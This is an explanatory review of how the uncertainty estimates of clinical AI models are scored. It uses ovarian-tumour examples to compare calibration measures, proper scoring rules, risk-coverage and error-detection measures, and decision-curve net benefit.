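# Evaluating AI uncertainty for decisions that clinicians and AI make together

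## How clinical AI reports uncertainty and how benchmarks score it

Clinical AI models estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease from an image, measurements or a written record. Many also output a certainty score, a number that expresses how likely a given prediction is to be right. Researchers usually grade these scores on stored cases with known diagnoses, using general statistics that aren't specific to medicine. It is less clear what a good grade means for patients when a clinician and a model decide together, and researchers disagree about how to find out.

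### One patient, three uses for a score

Take a woman whose ultrasound shows a mass on one ovary. If the mass is probably benign, doctors generally monitor it with further scans or, if it causes symptoms, remove it at a regional hospital by minimally invasive surgery. If they suspect cancer, her chances of survival are better with a specialist cancer surgeon. Doctors can't biopsy the mass, because a biopsy can spread a malignant tumour. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025) gives this background and adds that expert ultrasound examiners are scarce even in high-income countries. Suppose a model analyses her scan and outputs a 12% probability that the mass is malignant. Her doctors could do three things with that output.

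They could compare it with a decision threshold, the probability of disease above which treating or testing is worth its harms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk of malignancy in ovarian tumours, as its running example. A commonly recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every woman with cancer who gets the operation she needs. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a systematic review, also supports 10% as the threshold for referring patients to an oncology centre instead of operating at a local hospital. At 12%, our patient would be referred. But *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI* (Karlsen, Dreisler and colleagues, 2026), a study of 966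 patients in Denmark, found no consensus on the referral threshold and suggested 15% for general gynaecology clinics, which would mean not referring her.

Her hospital could instead use the model's certainty to decide who reads the scan. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues) examines a scheme in which the model's diagnosis stands if its certainty score exceeds a preset cut-off, and a doctor reads every other case. Handing a case to the doctor is called deferral (other papers call it abstention or referral), and the share of cases the model answers itself is its coverage. The cut-off applies to the model's certainty about its own label. A 12% risk of malignancy is an 88% probability of "benign", so the scan goes to a doctor if the cut-off is 90% but not if it is 80%.

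The last option is to show the uncertainty to the clinician, who then makes the decision. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual rationale, that experts can take extra care over uncertain predictions and rely more on certain ones. How the uncertainty affects the decision then depends on the clinician rather than on a fixed rule.

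### Where the score comes from

A model that classifies images typically assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The simplest certainty score is the largest probability, which is 0.88 for our patient.

A second score uses the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly the model has spread them:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the diagnoses.

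Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability. With two diagnoses, it peaks at 0.69, when each has 50%. Our patient's entropy is 0.37. High entropy means low certainty, so researchers flip its sign to get a certainty score. With only two diagnoses, this score ranks patients in the same order as top probability. With more diagnoses, the order can differ. A patient with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same top probability as one with 50%, 25% and 25%, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

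Both scores use the model's probabilities as given, which may be unwise. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a neural network's last step only rescales its raw outputs to lie between 0 and 1. This rescaling does not ensure that the results match observed frequencies.

A third family of scores measures how much the prediction changes when something incidental changes. In an ensemble, engineers train several versions of the model from different random starting points and measure the spread of their answers. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by running it many times with random parts switched off. Test-time augmentation runs one network on many slightly altered copies of the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on a collection of more than 242,000 retinal photographs,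 using five ensemble members, 50 dropout runs and 20 altered copies. Dropout and ensembles were already the most common methods when Kurz and colleagues reviewed 22 medical imaging papers from 2016 to 2021, so the methods have changed rather little. For language models that answer medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) derives certainty from semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers to one question differ in meaning, and evaluates it with the same statistics that imaging researchers use.

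Ensembles also offer a way to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the case itself, such as when the scan is blurred or when benign and malignant masses of a given kind look alike. More training data would not reduce it much. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data, perhaps because the tumour is rare or the scanner is new to the model. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction gives the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual members' predictions gives the aleatoric part. Subtracting the second from the first gives the disagreement between members, which stands for the epistemic part.

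Two small ensembles show how this works. In one, both members give our patient a 50% risk. In the other, one gives 5% and the other 95%. Both ensembles have an average risk of 50% and a total entropy of 0.69. In the first, the members' average entropy accounts for the whole total. In the second, it accounts for only 0.20, and the remaining 0.49 is disagreement between the members. Konuk and colleagues caution that this split holds only under strong assumptions.

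### Prediction sets

A model can also report uncertainty as a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Hullman and colleagues describe the standard method, split conformal prediction. The developer sets aside cases that were not used in training and have known diagnoses. For each case, the developer computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so larger values mean worse predictions. The developer then sorts these values and picks a cut-off high enough to cover about 90% of them (with 99 cases, the 90th smallest value). For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cut-off.

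If the cut-off is 0.90, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 10% to be included in the set, and our patient's set is "benign or malignant". If the cut-off is 0.85, a diagnosis needs at least 15%, and her set is just "benign".

The guarantee holds on average over patients, assuming that new patients resemble those set aside. It does not mean that this woman's set has a 90% chance of containing her true diagnosis, a misreading that Hullman and colleagues found in applied papers. Set coverage is the share of sets that contain the true diagnosis. Jebeli and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage on their retinal photographs and got between about 86% and 95%, depending on the disease, model and method.

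### Measures that grade the probability

Five standard measures recur in this literature, and a toy example with five women can illustrate most of them. In the example, the model labels a mass malignant if it estimates the probability of cancer to be above 50%.

| Woman | Probability of cancer | Truth | Model's label | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | benign | benign | 98% |
| B | 10% | cancer | benign (wrong) | 90% |
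| C | 30% | benign | benign | 70% |
| D | 60% | benign | cancer (wrong) | 60% |
| E | 95% | cancer | cancer | 95% |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability and what happened:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of patients, pᵢ is the probability of disease for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if she has the disease and 0 if not. Woman A contributes 0.0004 and woman B contributes 0.81. The average over all five patients is 0.25, and a lower score is better.

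The log-likelihood averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome:

Log-likelihood = (1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The average for the five women is −0.73. Papers usually reverse the sign so that lower is better, and report 0.73 as the negative log-likelihood or log loss. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the model had given woman B a risk of 0.1% instead of 10%, her contribution to the Brier sum would have risen from 0.81 to just under 1, the maximum. Her contribution to the log-loss sum, which has no maximum, would have risen from 2.3 to 6.9.

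Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If a patient's true risk is 20%, a model that reports 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Reporting 10% worsens the score to 0.17, and reporting 40% worsens it to 0.20.

Calibration is a narrower idea. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the patients given 20%, about 20% have the disease. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The evaluator sorts predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities, takes the gap between stated and observed in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

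ECE = Σ (nⱼ/n) × |observed frequencyⱼ − average stated probabilityⱼ|

where nⱼ is the number of predictions in group j. Five patients are too few for this, so take 100. The model gives 60 of them a risk of 10%, and 15% of those turn out to have the disease. It gives the other 40 a risk of 70%, and 50% of them have it. The gaps are 5 and 20 percentage points, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. Some papers compute the same quantity from the certainty score and the model's accuracy rather than from the probability and frequency of disease. The result also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, as Van Calster and colleagues note. Jebeli and colleagues use ten groups, while *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training methods for calibration, uses fifteen.

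### Measures that grade the ordering

The other two measures depend only on whether the model's mistakes rank among its least certain answers, not on the size of the certainty scores.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) imitates deferral. The evaluator ranks all predictions from most to least certain, keeps only the top one and records the error rate, then keeps the top two, and so on until all are in. AURC is the average of those error rates. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian disorders, states it in a form equivalent to this:

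AURC = (1/n) Σ rₘ, for m = 1 to n

where rₘ is the error rate among the m most certain predictions. In the toy example the order is A, E, B, C, D, with mistakes on B and D. The successive error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. Lower is better.

The area under the curve for detecting the model's own errors (AUCmis) treats the certainty score as a test for mistakes. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of AI for brain tumours, gives the plain reading: the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct case. As a formula:

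AUCmis = (pairs in which the wrong prediction has the lower certainty score + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction)

The five women form six such pairs. In five of them, the wrong label came with less certainty than the correct one, so AUCmis is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is woman B's wrong label, which came with more certainty than woman C's correct one. An AUCmis of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

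Halving every certainty score would not change AURC or AUCmis, because the patients would stay in the same order. Halving the probabilities would generally change ECE, the Brier score and the log-likelihood. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise says that risk-coverage measures evaluate ranking, ECE checks calibration group by group, and the Brier score and log loss score the probability itself. AURC and AUCmis are not proper scoring rules. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that a model can improve its AURC by exaggerating its uncertainty on predictions that are likely to be wrong.

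Of the two ordering measures, AURC depends on both how many mistakes the model makes and where they fall in the ordering, while AUCmis depends only on where they fall.

### The model that gives everyone the base rate

ECE is probably the best known of the five measures. Its well-known weakness is that a model can score perfectly without distinguishing between patients. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, describes a classifier that ignores its input and predicts the same overall frequencies for everyone. If 10 of 100 women with ovarian masses have cancer, this classifier gives each woman a risk of 10%. Its ECE is zero because exactly 10% of them have cancer, but a doctor who knew the base rate would learn nothing from it.

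Another model does separate the patients by risk. It gives 20 of the women a risk of 40%, and 8 of them have cancer. It gives the other 80 a risk of 2.5%, and 2 of them have cancer, so it is also perfectly calibrated. Neither model gives anyone a risk above 50%, so both label every mass benign and miss the same ten cancers.

| Measure | What it grades | Base-rate model | Separating model |
|---|---|---|---|
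| ECE | probability | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | probability | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Negative log-likelihood | probability | 0.325 | 0.228 |
| AURC (ties in random order) | ordering | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| AUCmis | ordering | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Every measure except ECE favours the second model. A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which *VOLTA* writes as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, shows why. The uncertainty term reflects how mixed the outcomes are, and at a base rate of 10% it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for any model. Resolution is higher when a model gives different risks to groups whose outcome rates differ. It is zero for the base-rate model and 0.0225 for the second model. Reliability, the penalty for miscalibration, is zero for both models, and it is the only one of the three terms that ECE tracks.

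A Brier score also means little without the base rate. A model that predicts the base rate for every patient scores 0.09 when 10% of patients have the disease and 0.25 when half do, although it is equally uninformative in both settings.

### When the measures disagree

Real benchmarks show the same kind of conflict between measures. In the retinal study by Jebeli and colleagues, a general-purpose vision model was good at separating photographs with age-related macular degeneration from those without. Given one of each, it assigned the higher probability to the diseased one about 91% of the time, but it was poorly calibrated on that disease (ECE 0.257). On diabetic retinopathy it separated photographs less well (79%) but was far better calibrated (ECE 0.045). Averaging a specialised eye model's predictions over altered copies of the photographs made it worse at detecting macular degeneration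 but improved both its ECE and its AURC. Ranking cases by the spread of an ensemble, which takes more computation, gave a worse AURC than ranking them by the top probability in all nine combinations of disease and model.

Konuk and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with seven methods applied to ovarian ultrasound images. An ordinary ensemble had the best ECE. SWAG, which samples networks from a single training run, had the best log-likelihood and AURC but the second-worst ECE. SVGD, which trains several networks jointly, had the best AUCmis but the worst AURC, probably because it was the weakest of the seven at diagnosis and AUCmis does not penalise a model for making more mistakes. The differences were often small and the test set had only 278 patients, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

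A hospital choosing between such models needs some idea of what an uncertainty estimate is for. Researchers have defended four views:

- An estimate should be statistically honest, so that about 12% of the women given a 12% risk turn out to have cancer, and calibration measures and proper scoring rules are the way to check.
- What counts is the cost of the decisions an estimate leads to, which researchers can measure with net benefit: true positives minus false positives, with the false positives weighted by the odds at the decision threshold.
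- Clinician and model form one system, and the right test is a joint risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate of the two together against the share of cases the model answers.
- An estimate is only as good as what clinicians do with it, which calls for reader studies, experiments in which clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without the AI's help.

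## The case for calibrated probabilities

The view that an estimate should be statistically honest rests on a short argument from decision theory. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't, each compared with not treating. Treatment is worthwhile on average if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

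p × B > (1 − p) × H

p > H / (H + B)

The second line is the first rearranged, and its right-hand side is the decision threshold. If extensive surgery does nine times as much good for a woman with ovarian cancer as it does harm to a woman with a benign mass, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Schneider and colleagues write the same rule in terms of costs, with the threshold equal to the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative.

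### One number for people who disagree

Under this rule the model supplies p, while H and B come from the doctor and the patient, so people with different values can use the same model. According to Van Calster and colleagues, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds of 5% to 40% for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two cancers. A woman with a 12% risk should have the extensive operation under the 5% threshold and the conservative one under the 40% threshold. A model that output only "operate" or "don't operate" would have one trade-off built in, and most of these clinicians would disagree with it.

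For the same reason, Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing a threshold statistically. Some researchers pick the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). This treats the two as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold at the share of patients who have the disease. Among the 894 women in their ADNEX data, that share was 49%, far above any threshold the clinicians considered reasonable.

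The rule works only if p is right. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2025) shows that if a model is perfectly calibrated, a doctor who puts its probabilities straight into the rule gets the lowest expected cost achievable from the model's output alone, whatever the costs of the errors. Someone who could also see the scan might do better.

For example, the model from the previous section that separates women by risk gives 20 women a risk of 40% and 80 women a risk of 2.5%, and both figures match the observed cancer rates. With a 10% threshold, doctors refer the 20 women and catch eight of the ten cancers. If every probability is divided by five, the model outputs 8% and 0.5%. The women stay in the same order, and AURC and AUCmis don't change. But doctors who apply the 10% threshold now refer nobody and miss all ten cancers.

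### What medical statisticians recommend

Medical statisticians have argued for calibrated probabilities for years, mostly about models simpler than today's. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The comparison included the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random patient who develops the disease has a higher estimated risk than a random patient who does not. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly better AUROC than QRISK2-2011, at 0.776 against 0.771, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would be eligible for treatment under QRISK2, and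 206 under NICE Framingham. A health service that chose on AUROC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and made nearly twice as many men eligible for treatment.

Calibration also matters where no one applies a threshold. The 2019 paper gives the example of a couple who ask how likely in vitro fertilisation is to lead to a live birth. They need the probability itself and may plan their lives around it. A model that greatly overestimates it gives them false hope, however well it ranks couples.

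A model can lose its calibration when another hospital uses it, because patients, referral habits and measurements differ. In another of the paper's examples, researchers developed a model of obstructive coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its risk estimates for the Innsbruck patients were too high overall and too extreme, even though the disease was more common there (44% against 31%). Re-estimating the model on the Innsbruck data improved its calibration. Any claim that a model is calibrated should therefore include where and when its calibration was measured, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend continued monitoring in each local setting.

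*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) assesses 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, as the Brier score and the log-likelihood are, and it should either be purely statistical or assess decisions with false positives and false negatives weighted by their consequences. Seventeen measures met both requirements, and 14 met one. The F1 score, which combines the share of diseased patients who are flagged with the share of flagged patients who are diseased, met neither.

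The guidance treats four items as essential to report:

- AUROC.
- A calibration plot, which shows observed frequency against estimated risk, preferably as a smooth curve.
- A measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, over a range of reasonable thresholds.
- A plot of the estimated risks of patients with and without the disease.

It advises against accuracy, F1 and nine other measures. ECE, the Brier score and the log-likelihood fall in between, as acceptable but not essential. The statisticians who defend calibration most firmly therefore don't ask for the calibration statistic that AI researchers usually report. (The preprint of the guidance does classify ECE as strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best score. That is hard to square with the base-rate model's ECE of zero.)

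Van Calster and colleagues reject accuracy as a performance measure, and the ADNEX model shows why. In the group of 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. They corrected this with logistic recalibration, which shifts and stretches the probabilities but keeps the women in the same order of risk. ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017, and AUROC stayed at 0.91. But accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, because the recalibrated model flagged about 13 more cancers and 105 more benign masses, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. A doctor who accepts nine unnecessary operations per cancer found should still prefer the recalibrated model, because it flags only about eight more benign masses for each extra cancer.

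However, the preference should be slight. Net benefit at that threshold rose only from 0.443 to 0.444, although recalibration had removed about four fifths of the calibration error. The correction also appears to have been fitted and tested on the same women, which would make the recalibrated model look better than it is. The example is good evidence against relying on accuracy, but weaker evidence that better calibration makes a large difference to decisions.

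### Does calibration help with deferral?

The threshold rule concerns treatment, but a hospital may also use certainty scores to decide which cases go to a doctor. *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2023) tested whether calibration matters for that decision too, using data on the detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The tests varied the network's architecture, the uncertainty method and the amount of training data. Referring the most uncertain cases to a doctor worked better when the model was well calibrated, and the relationship was strong.

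That finding alone might just mean that a well-trained network tends to be good at both. But recalibrating a network after training also helped deferral to pick out the cases that were hard to classify, which is harder to explain this way.

Simple recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, but it can change the order of their certainty scores, which determines who goes to a doctor first. Suppose a model underestimates risk and gives one patient a 20% probability of disease and another 75%. Its certainty scores are 80% for "healthy" and 75% for "diseased", so the second patient goes first. If the observed frequencies of disease for such patients are 36% and 87%, the recalibrated certainty scores are 64% and 87%, and the first patient should go first. Recalibration can improve deferral in this way, but it is unclear whether this explains the retinopathy result.

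Calibration also makes a cut-off easy to interpret. If the certainty scores are calibrated, about one in ten labels with a score of 90% is wrong, and a hospital can decide whether to accept that error rate.

### A dispute over how to measure it

Ferrer and Ramos accept the threshold rule but think that researchers should evaluate models with proper scoring rules and use calibration measures only to diagnose faults during development, because a proper scoring rule can be built directly from decisions. An evaluator assigns a loss to each error, uses the model's probability to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, and records the actual loss once the truth is known. The average loss over patients is a proper score. The Brier score and log loss average such losses over many possible thresholds, although Schneider and colleagues object to the weights involved.

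ECE has no such basis, because Ferrer and Ramos show that no proper scoring rule gives rise to the absolute gap between stated and observed frequencies that ECE uses. They also point out that evaluators estimate the observed frequencies from the test cases themselves, so chance variation in a small test set looks like miscalibration. In a simulation with 400 cases, ECE indicated a small calibration problem in probabilities that were calibrated by construction. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the usual version of ECE checks only the highest probability. That could matter to a doctor who wants to know whether a 5% chance of something dangerous is really 5%.

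Their experiments on real data were not medical. One speech system had an ECE of only 0.086, yet its log loss was almost twice that of a model that always outputs the base rate. Recalibration cut its log loss to under 1% of the base-rate model's, so nearly all of the original loss came from miscalibration, despite the low ECE. In another experiment, an uncalibrated image classifier had a lower log loss than a recalibrated competitor, and its decisions incurred lower penalties under all three sets of penalties they tried, so a buyer who insisted on calibration would have chosen the worse model.

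In place of ECE they propose calibration loss:

Calibration loss = score before recalibration − score after recalibration

The score is a proper scoring rule for which lower is better, and the developer fits the recalibration on separate data. The result is how much simple recalibration would improve the score. Ferrer and Ramos go further and say that measuring a system's calibration has no practical use if nobody can change the system. This seems too strong for medicine. A doctor who can't alter the software but knows that it underestimates risk can still act at a lower stated probability, and she could use a calibration plot to estimate roughly how much lower.

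### What the defenders concede

Both camps agree that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions. Suppose a model gives 50 patients a risk of 10% and another 50 a risk of 30%, and 20% of each group turn out to have the disease. If the evaluator keeps the groups separate, the stated risk is off by 10 percentage points in each, and ECE is 0.10. If the evaluator pools them, the average stated risk and the observed frequency are both 20%, and ECE is zero. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. It is 0.10 whether a model overestimates everyone's risk by 10 points or underestimates it by 10, although the first error leads to overtreatment and the second to undertreatment.

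A more serious limitation is that a model can be calibrated across a population but wrong about the groups within it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 women a 20% risk of cancer, and 20 of them have it. Of the 50 women past menopause, 15 have cancer, compared with 5 of the 50 younger women. The model is perfectly calibrated for the 100 women together, but the risk is 30% for the older women and 10% for the younger women. If the threshold for the extensive operation is 15%, all 50 younger women would have it even though their actual risk is below the threshold.

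Calibration for every combination of patient characteristics would solve this, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. They instead advise drawing separate calibration plots for important subgroups, as they do for ADNEX by menopausal status. One suggested minimum for a precise curve is 200 patients with the disease and 200 without, which few hospitals will have for a rare tumour in a small subgroup.

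Advocates of calibration also concede that it is a poor measure of how well a model separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so the guidance also calls for AUROC. The guarantee assumes that doctors follow the threshold rule. They may not, and in some experiments miscalibrated advice led to better decisions.

### How far current medical models meet the standard

Two papers from June 2026 tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) gave twelve of these models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight image types, such as CT scans and skin photographs. They collected ten answers per question and compared eight methods of estimating uncertainty. Each method uses the probabilities the model assigns to its output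 words, the agreement between repeated answers, or the distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings.

The models answered between 34% and 47% of the questions correctly. Across all combinations of model and method, ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.59, and AUCmis ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The combination with the lowest ECE had an AUCmis of 0.55, so it was barely better than chance at finding the model's mistakes. In most models, the method that found mistakes best used the probability of the chosen option's letter. On MedGemma-4B, a model built for medicine, that method had an ECE of 0.56.

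Fazla and colleagues found that the quality of the uncertainty estimates depended more on the model's accuracy than on the estimation method. The estimates were worst on the kinds of images where the model made the most mistakes. When they replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", accuracy collapsed but the models' uncertainty hardly changed. A clinician would most need a warning when the true diagnosis is missing from the list, and these models did not give one. High uncertainty on the original question did, however, predict which answers would fail after the change.

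These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the only proprietary one is GPT-4.1 Mini. Stronger models may do better if uncertainty estimates improve with accuracy, but this test can't confirm that. Greater size alone did not reliably improve the estimates. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the best AUCmis rose from 0.66 to 0.72, but the best ECE worsened from 0.13 to 0.20.

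Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) prepared four versions of each training question, with the image either present or blacked out and the answer options either original or altered. They had the model answer each version ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target for its stated confidence. A penalty based on the Brier score moved the stated confidence towards that target. Other penalties kept it from collapsing to extreme values, made it respond when the image was blacked out, and preserved the model's ability to answer.

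On MedGemma-4B, this cut average ECE across three benchmarks from 0.416 to 0.155, though results differed widely between benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the Brier score the retrained model would get if it stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Benchmark | ECE before and after | AUCmis before and after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
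| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.63, 0.93 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.53, 0.64 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.179 |

On OmniMedVQA, ECE got slightly worse, but the stated confidence became far better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A rival method, which combines answers to several differently worded prompts, had a much lower ECE of 0.050 but an AUCmis of only 0.69. Senoglu and colleagues attribute such low ECE to confidence scores that cluster near the average accuracy, which is a milder form of giving everyone the base rate. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the three datasets, the retrained model was right 23% of the time. Its ECE had fallen by more than two thirds, but it would still have had a better Brier score if it had stated 23% confidence in every answer.

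## The case for scoring uncertainty by the cost of decisions

Researchers can compute ECE or a Brier score without specifying what a doctor would do with the model's answer. Some see this as the main fault of such scores and would rather compare models by the decisions they lead to and how serious the resulting mistakes are.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The standard tool for this in medicine is decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted to get around two problems: measures of discrimination and calibration don't directly show clinical value, and full decision analyses are too unwieldy for routine use. Their method needs only one number from the user, the decision threshold t. At a 10% threshold, each false positive cancels one ninth of a true positive.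 For any threshold, the fraction is t/(1 − t), the odds at the threshold:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The result is in units of true positives, so a net benefit of 0.058 is equivalent to finding 58 cancers per 1,000 patients with no false positives.

Take 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and two models that answer only yes or no.

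| Policy | Cancers found | False alarms | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 200 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| Model B | 90 | 320 | 0.054 | 0.073 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A is better for a doctor with a 10% threshold, and model B is better for a doctor with a 5% threshold. B finds ten more cancers than A and raises 120 more false alarms, or twelve per extra cancer. The ranking changes at a threshold of 1/13, or 7.7%, which means accepting exactly twelve false alarms to find one more cancer. The two doctors could agree on every fact about the models and still be right to choose differently, because they accept different numbers of false alarms for each extra cancer found.

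If a model outputs probabilities, the threshold also determines who gets treated, so the counts change with it. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold over a reasonable range, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. The next table gives four points on these curves for the model from earlier sections. That model assigns 20 women a 40% risk (8 have cancer) and 80 women a 2.5% risk (2 have cancer). The last column is for the same model with every risk divided by five.

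| Threshold | Treat everyone | Calibrated model | Risks divided by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.050 | 0 |

Dividing the risks by five makes the model worthless at thresholds of 10% and 20%. It does no harm at a threshold of 5%, because no patient's risk crosses the threshold. The ECE of the version with divided risks is 0.08 whatever the doctor's threshold. Decision curves also show that the model that gives every patient the base rate of 10% never improves on a policy that needs no model. Its net benefit is the same as treating everyone when the threshold is below 10%, and the same as treating no one when the threshold is above 10%.

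A clinician comparing two models may find that the one that ranks patients better is also miscalibrated. *Decision curve analysis*, an article about confidence intervals for net benefit, cites a study of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model ranked patients better (AUROC 0.67, against 0.61 for the PCPT model) but was somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit combines the effects of ranking and calibration in one unit, so it can show whether the Sunnybrook model's better ranking outweighs its miscalibration at a given threshold.

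### The costs that ordinary scores assume

Schneider and colleagues argued in June 2026 that general scores either assume particular costs without stating them or match no costs at all. That would be a drawback even for benchmark designers, who seem to have a good reason to use a general score because they often don't know what threshold the eventual users will have.

Suppose a false positive costs c and a missed disease costs 1 − c, so that the two add up to 1. The decision threshold is then c itself. At any one threshold, ranking models by average cost gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit, which follows from a formula in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). Schneider and colleagues call a score decision-aligned if there is some fixed set of weights on the possible values of c for which the score always ranks predictions as their weighted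 average cost would, ties included:

h(score) = ∫ cost(c) π(c) dc

Here cost(c) is the average cost of the decisions when false positives cost c, π(c) is the weight on that value of c, and h is any strictly increasing function. π is called a prior because it works like a belief about which costs users will face.

The Brier score meets the definition, and a little calculus recovers its weights. A woman with cancer and a stated risk of p goes untreated at every threshold above p, at a cost of 1 − c. A healthy woman with the same stated risk gets treated at every threshold below p, at a cost of c. With a weight of 2 on every threshold, the totals are:

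Woman with cancer: ∫ 2(1 − c) dc from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

Healthy woman: ∫ 2c dc from 0 to p = p²

These equal the two women's contributions to the Brier score. The same calculation with different weights gives the negative log-likelihood or accuracy.

| Score | Weight on threshold c | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 everywhere | Half the weight is on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a missed disease |
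| Log-likelihood | 1/(c(1 − c)) | Thresholds from 0.1% to 1% get more weight than those from 5% to 20% |
| Accuracy | All on 50% | A missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad |

Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights pathological. That seems too strong for the Brier score, since equal weights are a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the decision, but doctors usually know something about it. The Brier score puts only 15% of its weight on thresholds between 5% and 20%, and Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that it is inadequate for clinical settings where only a narrow range of thresholds matters. *A Consequentialist Critique* accepts the point and proposes averaging over only the relevant range.

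No choice of weights makes ECE, AURC or AUCmis decision-aligned with yes/no decisions. The proof uses the fact that the total cost of these decisions is a sum over patients, and each patient's share depends only on her own predicted risk and outcome. So if changing one patient's predicted risk lowers the total, it does so regardless of the risks predicted for everyone else.

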